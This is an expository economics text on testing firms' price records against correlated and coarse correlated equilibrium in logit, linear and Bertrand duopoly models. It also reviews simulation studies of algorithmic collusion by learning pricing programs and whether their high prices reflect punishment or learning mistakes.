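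An outcome $d$ is *jointly incoherent* if the observer can choose stakes $\eta$ so that her total winnings from the players, $S_\eta(a)$, are at least zero at every combination $a$ and positive at $d$. Only the total matters to her, because the players all pay in the same currency. All other outcomes are *jointly coherent*. Nau and McCardle proved that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when some correlated equilibrium gives it positive probability. Their proof also uses a variant of Farkas' lemma, but replaces the frequency equations with the single requirement $q(d)>0$.

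One of their examples, which they take from Bernheim, shows what adding up over the players achieves:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **Middle** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Row might play Top because he expects Right, or Bottom because he expects Left. Column might play Right because she expects Bottom, or Left because she expects Top. Each of these actions is a best reply to some belief, so neither player looks foolish when considered alone. But each relies on outguessing the other, and they can't both succeed. The observer sets a stake of 1 on every alternative to Top, Bottom, Left and Right, and none on the alternatives to Middle and Centre. The observer wins 3 if the players avoid both Middle and Centre, 1 if they avoid exactly one of them, and nothing if they play both. Only Middle-Centre is jointly coherent,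 so a record of this game is compatible only if row always plays Middle and column always plays Centre.

Nau and McCardle also use their observer to prove that correlated equilibria exist, without relying on Nash's theorem. Whatever stakes she sets, each player can randomise so that following her implied advice would leave the probability of each of his actions unchanged. His expected gain or loss from following it is then zero, whatever the others do. The same argument shows that for any of Chambers and colleagues' contracts, there are price frequencies from which the observer can't profit.

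Other authors have characterised correlated equilibrium in similar terms. *Exchangeable Equilibria, Part I* (2013) describes a result by Hillas, Kohlberg and Pratt about an observer who repeatedly watches a game while the players have no access to its history. The long-run distribution of play is a correlated equilibrium if and only if she has no helpful advice to give the players. She can base her advice on what the players did together, which the observer of price frequencies never sees. More recently, Brandl derived correlated equilibrium from axioms about a mediator's recommendations, including that the mediator should never recommend a dominated action.

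Joint coherence restricts which combinations of actions can occur, while the frequency test restricts how often each firm can use each action. All four price combinations in the discount game are jointly coherent, since one of the three-way draws contains High-High and the other contains Low-Low. If two firms charge High on all 1,000 days, each day therefore satisfies Nau and McCardle's condition. The frequency test still rejects the record as a whole, because in a correlated equilibrium where both firms charge High equally often, each can do so on at most two days in three.

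## Which prices the test accepts in standard models of competition

In the discount game, the test accepts a third of all possible pairs of price frequencies, but that share depends on the game's payoffs. Economists usually model price competition with a demand curve, and in the most common of these models the test accepts far less, often a single price. The amount depends mainly on how similar the firms' products and costs are.

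### A game with three prices

Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, use a small model in which two firms sell similar but not identical products. Each customer buys from one of the firms or from neither. If the firms charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, firm $i$ serves a share

$$q_i=\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

of all customers. The 2 is the quality of each product, and the 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. The number 0.25, usually written $\mu$, measures how weakly customers respond to prices. The smaller it is, the more of them switch to the cheaper firm. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so firm $i$ earns $(p_i-1)q_i$. Economists call this *logit* demand, and *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes the logit duopoly as the standard benchmark in research on algorithmic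 collusion.

If the firms could choose any price, each would set $p=1+0.25/(1-q)$, or about 1.473, in the Nash equilibrium. A monopolist that owned both products would set $p=1+0.25/(1-2q)$, or about 1.925, which is higher because it keeps customers who switch between its products. In the three-price game, each firm can charge the Nash price, the monopoly price or the midpoint between them, 1.699. The firms are identical, so the table gives either firm's profit for each combination of its own price and its rival's.

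| Own price | Rival at 1.473 | Rival at 1.699 | Rival at 1.925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.473 (Nash)** | 0.2229 | 0.3098 | 0.3679 |
| **1.699 (midpoint)** | 0.1854 | 0.3039 | 0.4100 |
| **1.925 (monopoly)** | 0.1180 | 0.2197 | 0.3375 |

Both firms would earn more at the midpoint between the Nash and monopoly prices than at the Nash price. Their collusion index there is about 0.7 rather than 0.5 because profit rises steeply at first and flattens as prices approach the monopoly level.

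The monopoly price earns less than the midpoint in every column, which means that the midpoint *strictly dominates* it. A strictly dominated price can't occur in a correlated equilibrium, because a firm told to charge it would gain by switching, whatever its rival had been told. With the monopoly price ruled out for both firms, only the first two columns matter, and in both of them the midpoint earns less than the Nash price (0.1854 against 0.2229, and 0.3039 against 0.3098). The midpoint earns more than the Nash price only against a rival that charges the monopoly price. The only record compatible with a correlated equilibrium is therefore one in which both firms always charge the Nash price.

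The outside observer can enforce this verdict with one list of fees. She advises each firm to lower its price by one step whenever it would have set a price above the Nash price. Her fee is zero for the Nash price, 0.0059 for the midpoint and 0.036 for the monopoly price. The contract is acceptable because her fees never exceed the firms' total gain from the advice.

| Prices the firms would have charged | Total fees | Total gain |
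|---|---|---|
| Nash, Nash | 0 | 0 |
| Nash, midpoint | 0.0059 | 0.0375 |
| Nash, monopoly | 0.0360 | 0.0674 |
| Midpoint, midpoint | 0.0118 | 0.0119 |
| Midpoint, monopoly | 0.0419 | 0.0422 |
| Monopoly, monopoly | 0.0720 | 0.1450 |

In the fifth row, the firm at the midpoint loses 0.042 by following the advice, because its rival is at the monopoly price. The rival gains 0.084 and can compensate it. The observer's expected profit is

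$$0.0059\,\big[m_1(\text{mid})+m_2(\text{mid})\big]+0.036\,\big[m_1(\text{mon})+m_2(\text{mon})\big],$$

which is positive as soon as either firm uses either higher price. This list rejects every incompatible record, though she could earn more against a particular one. If both firms always charged the monopoly price, for example, she could collect 0.0725 from each.

Two firms that always charge the midpoint fail the test by only a small margin. Each could gain 0.0059 per period by switching to another price, about 2% of its profit, so a small error about costs could change the result. The margin is small partly because the available prices are widely spaced. A firm free to choose any price against a rival at 1.699 would charge about 1.57 and gain 0.017, nearly three times as much.

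An auditor would reach the same verdict with the coarse condition alone. At every price combination except Nash-Nash, the two firms' gains from switching to the Nash price, each with its rival's price unchanged, add up to at least 0.0119. So if any other combination occurred, at least one firm would have earned more by charging the Nash price throughout. Firms can still keep prices at the midpoint by punishing each other for undercutting, but the resulting record would fail both conditions.

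### How general the result is

Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved a theorem that covers much more than three prices. It applies to *supermodular* games, in which, roughly, a firm has more to gain from raising its price when its rivals raise theirs. If strictly dominated prices are deleted repeatedly until none is left, the highest surviving prices form a Nash equilibrium, and so do the lowest. Every correlated equilibrium uses only surviving prices, so all compatible records lie between these two equilibria. If the game has only one Nash equilibrium in which no firm randomises, the test accepts only the record in which every firm always charges its price in that equilibrium.

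Logit profits satisfy the condition once they are converted to logarithms. The conversion is harmless because dominance depends only on which of two profits is larger. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the firms' shares of customers, $s_0$ the share who buy nothing and $c$ the unit cost, then

$$\frac{\partial^2 \log u_1}{\partial p_1\,\partial p_2}=\frac{s_1s_2}{\mu^2}>0,$$

so a higher price at firm 2 makes a higher price at firm 1 more attractive. There is only one equilibrium because this pull is weaker than the effect of a firm's own price:

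$$\frac{\partial^2 \log u_1}{\partial p_1^2}+\frac{\partial^2 \log u_1}{\partial p_1\,\partial p_2}=-\frac{1}{(p_1-c)^2}-\frac{s_1s_0}{\mu^2}<0 .$$

There can't be two equilibria, because moving from the lower to the higher would reduce the marginal benefit of a price rise for the firm whose price rose most, and that benefit must be zero at both. Milgrom and Roberts use a logit formula without the option of buying nothing, but including that option only makes the last expression more negative. The result therefore doesn't depend on the particular quality, cost and $\mu$ of the three-price game. Milgrom and Roberts also find a single equilibrium for linear demand and for demand with a constant elasticity of substitution.

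These calculations assume that firms can choose any price in a range. If prices come in steps, two neighbouring prices may both be equilibria. Suppose the firms in the logit model could charge only 1.42 or 1.52. When both charge 1.42, each earns 0.2002, and a firm that moved to 1.52 alone would earn 0.1971. When both charge 1.52, each earns 0.2422, and a firm that moved to 1.42 alone would earn 0.2375. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, and the test would accept firms that move together between the two prices. It still wouldn't accept prices far above the Nash level, because accepted prices must lie between the lowest and highest equilibria on the grid.

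In the discount game, by contrast, a High price at one firm makes Low more attractive to the other. With two firms, an analyst can still use the theorem by reversing the order of one firm's prices, a method that Milgrom and Roberts mention for competition in quantities. But the extreme equilibria are then High-Low and Low-High, and every possible record lies between them. The discount game is therefore one of the games in which, as Milgrom and Roberts warn, their bounds are too wide to be of much use.

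A different theorem, by Neyman (1997), in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games*, gives the same answer for some models without any deletion of prices. It concerns games with a *potential*, a single function that rises by exactly as much as a firm's profit does whenever that firm alone changes its action. If the potential is smooth and strictly concave and each firm chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set, such as an interval of prices, there is only one correlated equilibrium. A duopoly with linear demand is an example. Let $x_i$ be firm $i$'s margin over cost, and choose units so that

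$$u_1=x_1(A-x_1+d\,x_2),\qquad u_2=x_2(A-x_2+d\,x_1),$$

where $d$ measures how strongly a firm's sales respond to its rival's price compared with its own. The potential is $A(x_1+x_2)-x_1^2-x_2^2+d\,x_1x_2$, which is strictly concave for $d$ between 0 and 2. The test therefore accepts only the Nash margin, $A/(2-d)$.

Coarse correlated equilibrium can be more permissive in such games. Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta (2014), in *Improving Nash by coarse correlation*, study a class of two-player games with quadratic payoffs and a concave potential. They find that coarse correlated equilibria can pay more than the Nash equilibrium while correlated equilibria can't. In the linear duopoly, this depends on $d$. Suppose both firms' margins have mean $m$ and variance $v$, and their covariance is $\kappa$. A firm's profit minus what it could earn from the best fixed price is

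$$-\tfrac14\big(A-(2-d)m\big)^2-v+d\kappa .$$

The covariance can't exceed the variance. So if $d$ is below 1, meaning customers respond more to a firm's own price than to its rival's, the expression is negative unless both firms always charge the Nash price. Correlation helps only if $d$ is above 1, which would be odd in a market for ordinary goods. An auditor may lose little by checking the weaker condition when products differ enough to give linear or logit demand, but not when products are identical.

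### Identical goods

In Bertrand's model, firms sell the same product, and the firm with the lowest price serves every customer. Firms that tie for the lowest price share the customers equally. Jann and Schottmüller (2015) proved in *Correlated equilibria in homogeneous good Bertrand competition* that when firms have equal costs, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, in which the firms price at cost.

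Iterated dominance can't establish this, because if production costs nothing and a rival charges zero, a firm earns zero at every price, so every price is a best reply to something and none can be deleted. The proof in the working-paper version, Jann and Schottmüller (2014), instead relies on what firms would do near the top of the price range. Suppose costs are zero and customers pay up to $\bar p$ in some correlated equilibrium. Now let one firm charge $\tfrac34\bar p$ whenever the mediator recommends a price between $\tfrac34\bar p$ and $\bar p$. If it would have been the cheaper firm anyway, it loses at most $\tfrac14\bar p$ per unit. If its rival would have undercut it from within the same range, it now wins the market and earns $\tfrac34\bar p$ per unit. The two cases are equally likely, because the game is symmetric and an earlier step of the proof rules out ties at high prices. The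 firm therefore gains on average by disobeying, which can't happen in equilibrium. The argument works for any $\bar p$ above zero.

Prices in real markets move in steps, so equilibrium prices can be slightly above cost. Maiti and colleagues show that in a correlated equilibrium of a duopoly with equal costs, neither firm charges more than two steps above cost, and both always charge the same price. Suppose there are 100 possible prices from 1 cent to a dollar, production costs nothing, and customers buy one unit in total at any of these prices. If both firms charge 2 cents, each sells half a unit and earns 1 cent. A firm that undercut to 1 cent would sell the whole unit and still earn 1 cent. The test therefore accepts a record exactly when both firms have used only the prices 1 and 2 cents, and one firm has charged 2 cents as often as the other. If one firm charged 2 cents more often, its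 rival must sometimes have been charging 1 cent at the same time, and the firm would have gained by charging 1 cent instead.

### Unequal costs

The range of prices is much wider when one firm has a cost advantage. Jann and Schottmüller extended their theorem to firms with different costs and found that the market price can't exceed the second-lowest cost, which may be well above the lowest.

Below that limit, the test accepts many prices. Suppose firm 1 has no costs and firm 2 has a cost of 50 cents, again with one unit of demand and prices in cents. Firm 1 always charges 30 cents and firm 2 always charges 31. Firm 1 would lose customers by charging more and earn less per unit by charging less. Firm 2 sells nothing, but it could sell only by charging less than its cost. Neither firm gains by changing its price, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the same reasoning applies at every price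 up to 50 cents. Firm 2's price is a little strange, because it would lose 19 cents a unit if firm 1 raised its price, but firm 2 never has to sell at that price and so has no regret.

Maiti and colleagues prove that the high-cost firm earns nothing in any correlated equilibrium if the cost gap exceeds one price step. To see which equilibrium learning programs reach, they simulated two firms with 100 possible prices and constant demand. Firm 1's cost was 0, firm 2's was either 0.5 or 1, and the highest price allowed was 1. Both firms used a learning method that guarantees vanishing swap regret. After each round, each program received the profit it would have earned at every price. Each simulation ran for 10 million rounds, and the results combine 100 runs with different random seeds.

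When firm 2's cost was 0.5, customers most often paid about 0.5, the highest price a correlated equilibrium allows. When its cost was 1, they most often paid about 0.8, although equilibrium allowed prices up to 1. That price fell to about 0.7 when firm 1's program learned faster than firm 2's, and rose to about 0.9 when firm 2's learned faster. Maiti and colleagues explain that a fast-learning low-cost firm undercuts its rival earlier, while a fast-learning high-cost firm raises its price sooner to avoid selling at a loss.

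A short calculation explains why a cost of 0.5 fixes the price and a cost of 1 does not. Once firm 2 has been priced out, it earns zero at every price above firm 1's, so its program has no reason to prefer one of them. Suppose it spreads its choices evenly between firm 1's price $p$ and the maximum of 1. If firm 1 raised its price to $y$, it would still undercut its rival with probability $(1-y)/(1-p)$ and would earn

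$$\frac{y(1-y)}{1-p}.$$

This exceeds $p$ for some higher $y$ whenever $p$ is below one half, so firm 1 raises its price until it reaches about 0.5. If firm 2's cost is 0.5, no higher price is possible in equilibrium, and the price stays there. If firm 2's cost is 1, any price between 0.5 and 1 can persist, and which one does depends on the details of the learning.

A regulator would therefore see firm 1 charge 0.8 for a product that costs it nothing, and the record could pass the test. The price is high because firm 1's competitor has higher costs, not because the firms coordinate. The test can still reject some records in such a market, because the high-cost firm's prices must give the low-cost firm a reason not to charge more. If firm 2 always charged 0.9 and firm 1 always charged 0.5, the record would fail, since firm 1 could have raised its price to 0.89 without losing a customer.

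### High prices under the coarse condition

If identical firms only have to do as well as the best fixed price, they can keep prices high even with equal costs. Take two firms with no costs, one unit of demand and a monopoly price of 1. In every period, both charge the same random price $X$, drawn so that

$$\Pr(X\ge p)=\frac{1}{e\,p}\qquad\text{for } \tfrac1e\le p\le 1,$$

where $e\approx 2.718$. The price is never below $1/e\approx 0.37$, and it is exactly 1 with probability $1/e$. Its average is

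$$\int_0^1\Pr(X\ge p)\,dp=\frac1e+\int_{1/e}^1\frac{dp}{e\,p}=\frac2e\approx 0.74 .$$

Customers therefore pay about 74% of the monopoly price on average, and since the firms split the market, each earns $1/e$.

Suppose one firm commits to a fixed price $p$ between $1/e$ and 1 while the other keeps following the draw. The committed firm sells when the draw is above $p$, which happens with probability $1/(ep)$, so it earns $p\times 1/(ep)=1/e$. A fixed price below $1/e$ always sells but earns less than $1/e$, and a fixed price of 1 earns $1/(2e)$ because it never does better than a tie. No fixed price beats following the draw, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

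This joint distribution of prices is far from a correlated equilibrium. A firm told to charge 0.8 knows that its rival has been told the same, so it could charge 0.79, win the whole market and almost double its profit. Each firm's swap regret is therefore about $1/e$ per period, as large as its profit. A firm can't get this gain by charging a single fixed price, because its rival's price changes from one period to the next.

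In any coarse correlated equilibrium of this game, the firms' average profit is at most $1/e$. Maiti and colleagues show that any such equilibrium has a counterpart with the same total profit in which both firms always charge the same price. If each firm earns $u$ in this counterpart, no firm can earn more than $u$ by switching to a fixed price, so the probability that the common price exceeds $p$ is at most $u/p$. The average price is then at most $u+u\ln(1/u)$. It also equals $2u$, because the firms share all the revenue equally, so $\ln(1/u)\ge 1$ and $u\le 1/e$.

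In numerical work with constant, linear, quadratic and exponential demand, Maiti and colleagues found that the best symmetric coarse equilibrium gives each firm a share of monopoly profit that approaches roughly $1/e$ as the price steps get finer. For every non-increasing demand curve, they proved that two firms can each earn a smaller share, $1/(4e^2)$ or about 3.4% of monopoly profit. They also found high-price coarse equilibria for firms with unequal costs, where the high-cost firm can earn a fixed share of its own monopoly profit, although it earns nothing in a correlated equilibrium.

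Ordinary learning programs don't necessarily find these equilibria. To show that programs without external regret *can* reach a given equilibrium, Maiti and colleagues construct programs that run through a prearranged cycle of prices. If the rival departs from the cycle, the program switches permanently to a standard learning method. These programs have no external regret, but the firms would have had to agree on the cycle beforehand. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by contrast, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) found that prices converge to the competitive level when two sellers of identical goods both use learning methods from a common class. This class includes multiplicative weights, which gradually puts more weight on the actions that have earned most. An auditor who knows only that two programs have no external regret can't tell which of these cases applies.

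### More than two firms

With more firms, each gets a smaller share of the high price, but a firm that undercuts the others can still take the whole market. For $n$ firms with no costs and one unit of demand, the same calculation gives $nu\le u+u\ln(1/u)$, so each firm can earn at most $e^{1-n}$. A common random price with $\Pr(X\ge p)=e^{1-n}/p$ achieves this limit. The highest possible average price is $n\,e^{1-n}$.

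| Number of firms | Highest profit per firm | Highest average price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.736 |
| 3 | 0.135 | 0.406 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.199 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.092 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.040 |

The table sets both the monopoly price and monopoly profit to 1. Maiti and colleagues proved that total profit declines exponentially for every non-increasing demand curve, though with a looser bound proportional to $n\,e^{1-n/2}$. In their calculations for several demand curves, little profit likewise remains with more than five firms. The difference between the two equilibrium conditions therefore matters most in markets with two or three sellers.

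### When only one firm has low swap regret

In Maiti and colleagues' duopoly, prices stay high although firm 1 has no swap regret. The construction is easiest to follow when prices are continuous and costs are zero. Firm 1 draws a price $X$ that is at least $p$ with probability $\lambda/p$, for $p$ between $\lambda$ and 1. Firm 2 charges slightly more than $X$ half the time and $X/2$ the other half.

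At any price $X$, firm 1 sells in half of all periods and earns $X/2$ on average. To sell in every period it would have to charge just under $X/2$, which would earn no more. It therefore has no swap regret. Firm 2 sells half the time, at $X/2$, so it earns a quarter of the average of $X$, or

$$\tfrac14\,\lambda\big(1+\ln(1/\lambda)\big).$$

It could earn at most $\lambda$ from a fixed price. It has no external regret as long as $\ln(1/\lambda)\ge 3$, or equivalently $\lambda\le e^{-3}\approx 0.05$. At $\lambda=e^{-3}$, firm 1 earns about 10% of monopoly profit and firm 2 about 5%. These profits are modest, but they don't shrink as the price steps get finer.

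Arunachaleswaran and colleagues obtain much higher prices by letting one firm choose its strategy with the other's learning in mind. Firm 1 runs any program with no external regret, including one with no swap regret, and firm 2 chooses a policy that does well against it. Even if firm 2 can only draw its prices from a fixed distribution, without reacting to firm 1, both firms earn a constant share of monopoly revenue. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove this for identical goods and for a version of logit demand with fixed total sales. The constants they prove are small, but they report numerical evidence that the true constant is at least $2/e$.

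The lottery from the coarse equilibrium shows how prices can get that high. Suppose firm 2 draws its price from it afresh in each period. Against this lottery, every fixed price from $1/e$ up to just below 1 earns firm 1 the same amount, $1/e$. Firm 2 can adjust the lottery very slightly so that the top of that range is best, and a program that learns from its profits will settle there. Firm 1 then sells only when firm 2 draws a price of 1, which happens with probability $1/e$, and earns about $1/e$ on average. Firm 2 sells in all other periods and earns

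$$\int_{1/e}^{1}p\cdot\frac{1}{e\,p^2}\,dp=\frac1e .$$

Customers pay an average of $2/e$, the same as in the coarse equilibrium, although firm 2 never reacts to anything firm 1 does.

Firm 2's record nevertheless shows a large regret. With firm 1's prices held fixed near 1, firm 2 could have charged slightly less than firm 1 in every period and earned nearly 1 instead of $1/e$. In practice it would have gained much less, because firm 1's program would soon have lowered its prices too. The frequency test counts the full missed gain and rejects the record, even though firm 1 has no regret.

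Maiti and colleagues prove that if at least three firms have equal costs and two of them have no swap regret, the lowest price in the market is never more than two steps above cost, whatever the other firms do. At any higher price, at least one of these two firms would gain by undercutting, so the others can't keep the market price up by themselves.

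## What it means when pricing agents fail the test

If a record fails the test, no correlated equilibrium of the stage game could have produced it, because at least one firm would have earned more from a different price had its rivals' prices stayed the same. The firm may have had a good reason to pass up that gain, because its rivals would have answered a price cut with cuts of their own and it would have lost more later than it gained at first. Or it may have passed up the gain by mistake, because its program never learned that a price cut would be profitable. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call settled high prices *genuine* collusion in the first case and *spurious* in the second.

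A failed test doesn't distinguish collusive strategies from statistical mistakes. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that requiring vanishing swap regret exposes sellers whose algorithms make statistical mistakes as well as those whose algorithms learn collusive strategies such as tit-for-tat, in which a firm copies its rival's last move.

### High prices as best responses

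If both firms in the discount game charge High in every period, their record fails the test. Each firm misses a gain of 1 per period, so the outside observer could earn 2.

Now let the game go on indefinitely, with each firm valuing next period's profit at $\delta$ times this period's. The firms charge High until one of them charges Low, and then switch for good to the mixed Nash equilibrium, which pays each of them 5 on average. The threat is credible because neither firm can gain by leaving a Nash equilibrium. A firm that undercuts earns 7 once and 5 in every later period, so it does better to stay at High if

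$$\frac{6}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 7+\frac{5\delta}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta\ge\tfrac12 .$$

The threshold depends on which equilibrium the firms revert to. If the firm that undercut must then charge High while its rival charges Low, it earns only 4, and $\delta\ge 1/3$ is enough. No scheme can support constant High prices when $\delta$ is lower, because a firm can secure 4 by charging High, whatever its rival does. Reverting to the opposite equilibrium would not deter undercutting, because the firm that undercut would earn 7 for ever.

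In the three-price game, permanent reversion to the Nash price supports the monopoly price if

$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{0.4100-0.3375}{0.4100-0.2229}\approx 0.39,$$

and the midpoint price if $\delta$ is at least about 0.07. A firm that reprices daily and discounts profits by 10% a year has a $\delta$ above 0.999. Impatience will therefore rarely stop real firms from sustaining high prices this way, provided that their programs do react to a price cut.

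Suppose instead that each program in the discount game charges High whatever happens. Firm 1 could now charge Low forever and earn 7 per period instead of 6. Yet the record is the same as before, and so is the full list of both firms' daily prices, because the punishment in the earlier case worked as a deterrent and was never carried out.

### How a program can miss a profitable price

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how programs that can't punish anyone may still keep prices high. They study *Q-learning*, in which a program keeps a running estimate of each action's value, usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. Their programs store no past moves and count only current profit when valuing an action. They play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always gains by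 defecting, but both do better when neither defects than when both do.

The Nash and midpoint prices of the three-price game form such a dilemma, so its profits can illustrate the mechanism. While both programs charge the midpoint price, each estimates that it earns about 0.304. One of them tries the Nash price, earns 0.310 and switches. Its rival soon switches too, and both then earn 0.223. Each program now lowers its estimate for the Nash price every period. It rarely tries the midpoint price, so its estimate for that price stays at about 0.304, which is now too high. Before long both return to the midpoint, and the cycle repeats. Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. It disappears if a program updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed.

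The frequency test rejects these programs because they don't always charge the Nash price. The observer's fees represent money that a firm could have earned by pricing better, unless its rivals would have punished a price cut. In that case, the gain would have disappeared as soon as the firm tried to collect it.

Other programs go wrong because they ignore their rivals' prices when they estimate demand. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers that fit a straight line to their own prices and sales, as if each were a monopolist. A simplified calculation shows how this can raise prices. In the linear duopoly, firm 1 sells $A-x_1+d\,x_2$ units when the margins are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Suppose that in firm 1's data, firm 2's margin has tended to rise by $k$ whenever firm 1's rose by 1. Firm 1 will then conclude that raising its margin by 1 costs it only $1-dk$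 units of sales, when the true cost is 1. If both firms make the same mistake, their margins settle at

$$x=\frac{A}{2-d-dk}.$$

With $k=0$ this is the Nash margin, and with $k=1$ it is the monopoly margin. In one of Wu and Zeevi's examples, $A=2.5$, $d=0.4$ and there are no costs, so the formula gives prices from 1.56 to 2.08 as $k$ goes from 0 to 1. Their simulations of this example, each 10,000 periods long, include one that ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one in between. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) also finds high prices when sellers ignore their rivals, and its result doesn't require the sellers to run their algorithms exactly in sync.

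Wu and Zeevi prove that prices converge to the Nash level if the sellers keep varying their prices independently. They also find that a seller that tracks its rivals' prices earns strictly more than one in the same market that doesn't, and that tracking is every seller's best choice. High prices of this kind therefore depend on firms continuing to use inferior software.

Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, made punishment impossible in half of their experimental conditions by hiding rivals' prices. Four Q-learning agents either kept the same competitor throughout or met a randomly chosen one after each episode. Over 40 runs, keeping the same competitor raised profits by 0.27 of the gap between Nash and monopoly profit (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35). The effect was no weaker when agents couldn't see rivals' prices, and in those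 conditions it lasted until the end of training, when the difference had reached 0.52. Most of these prices left a profitable deviation open, so a check for missed gains would flag them even though a search for punishment would not.

### Genuine or spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues tested their distinction on two firms selling identical goods, with a unit cost of 1 and customers willing to pay up to 2. One group of Q-learning programs started with unrealistically high estimates of what every price would earn, and tried other prices as each one earned less than estimated. The second group tried prices at random. Neither group had any memory of past prices, so neither could punish a rival. The first group still settled far above cost, while the second almost always settled at 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. If both firms charge 1.07, their record passes the test.

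The two groups also differed when they could remember the previous period's prices. The optimistic programs charged high prices even when they gave future profits almost no weight, and they didn't punish price cuts. The random explorers priced competitively when they were impatient. When they were patient enough, they earned more than 80% of monopoly profit and punished any firm the experimenters forced to undercut. Calvano and colleagues conclude that spurious collusion comes from a particular way of exploring and that better learning methods can avoid it.

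Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar diagnosis in a different market, where programs bought and sold stored electricity. The programs quickly made decisions that looked collusive, which Abada and Lambin attribute to imperfect exploration rather than excessive sophistication. In their simulations, a regulator could improve the outcome by intervening while the programs learned. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, in *Collusion by mistake*, add that certain more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones, so technical progress might reduce the problem.

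Part of the disagreement is about what "collusion" means. Calvano and colleagues, like Harrington, reserve the word for schemes of reward and punishment. Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling a collusive channel even though it involves no intent or punishment. Customers pay the same high price either way, but the remedies differ. A firm whose program has missed a profitable price cut has good reason to fix it once someone points it out. But if the firm's rivals really would retaliate, it has no reason to cut its price, and an authority that wants lower prices must change the rules or the market.

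### What happens after a forced price cut

The best-known evidence of punishment comes from an experiment that Calvano and his co-authors published in 2020. Two Q-learning programs competed in the logit market that the three-price game comes from, but with 15 possible prices. Each program based its price on both firms' previous prices and valued the next period's profit at $\delta = 0.95$ of the current one. After hundreds of thousands of periods, prices settled at a level with a collusion index of about 0.85. The researchers then forced one program to undercut for a single period. The rival lowered its price in the next period, and both prices gradually climbed back. The forced cut reduced the undercutting firm's total profit in more than 95% of cases. As the theory predicts, prices were lower when the programs were less patient, with an index of only 0.16 at $\delta = 0.35$.

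In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. Prices settled at 1.775 on average, about two thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. After one firm was forced to cut its price, the rival lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, by 0.30 on average across all pairs. In 1,006 pairs, both firms returned to their earlier prices or price cycle. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. These results strongly support the pattern, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso doubt that it shows deterrence.

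They first forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival cut its price in response, much as it had after an undercut. Calvano and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of this objection by arguing that a firm that reverts forever to the Nash price after any departure also punishes price rises, so the reaction is consistent with genuine collusion. They admit it is puzzling that programs would learn to react this way.

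The return to high prices may be weaker evidence of punishment than it looks. In 914 of the pairs, the programs ended up at the same prices or cycle from all 225 possible starting points, so they would have returned after any disturbance. The 2020 experiment offers some evidence against a purely mechanical return, because after a small forced cut both firms first went even lower. But a learned table of responses need not lead straight back to high prices, so the further drop could occur without any scheme to punish.

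The most damaging finding is that in all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one firm could have earned more by changing its strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze one program's behaviour and calculated the best possible strategy against it, which earned 17.5% more on average than going along with the high prices. The three-price game shows how this can happen even when a simple undercut loses money. Suppose firm 2 charges the monopoly price unless firm 1 has just charged the midpoint, in which case it charges the Nash price for one period. If firm 1 also charges the monopoly price, its best one-period cut is to the midpoint. It gains 0.0725 immediately but loses at least 0.1146 in the next period. But firm 1 could charge the Nash price forever without provoking any response, and earn 0.3679 per period instead of 0.3375.

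The results were more favourable in the 2020 experiment, where both programs played best responses along the actual path of prices in about half of the sessions. Differences in training may explain some of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after two million periods and regularly restarted from random prices, whereas the 2020 programs trained until their strategies had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. Neither result suggests that the programs reliably deter every profitable deviation.

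When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had trained separately, without letting them learn further, 80% of the price increase above the Nash level disappeared. If each program had learned a general strategy for deterring rivals from cutting prices, more of the increase should have remained.

Even a real reaction to a price cut need not be a punishment. In this logit market, the best one-period reply is about 1.60 when the rival charges 1.775 and about 1.53 when the rival charges 1.60. A program that chose its best reply each period would therefore cut its price by about 0.07 after the rival cut from 1.775 to 1.60. The average cut that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso observed was about four times as large. Arslan and colleagues compared their agents with a program that always charges the best one-period reply. Where the rival could see the cut, this benchmark accounted for a third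 to a half of what had looked like punishment. After they subtracted it, their test for learned punishment was inconclusive.

### A faster learner

In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) replaced Q-learning with *soft actor-critic*, a method in which one neural network estimates how profitable each price will be and another chooses the price. He ran 100 duopolies in the same logit market for 50,000 periods each, about a twentieth as many as Q-learning needed. The collusion index ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 and averaged about 0.3. That average is lower than the score of about 0.4 that firms would get by choosing prices at random from the permitted range.

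Frick then forced each firm in turn to cut its price for one period. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of cases (95% confidence interval: 30% to 43%). In those cases the rival responded by cutting its own price, and the two firms then returned to the old level step by step, matching each other's prices. Of the cuts that were unprofitable when they lasted one period, 83% were still unprofitable when they lasted five.

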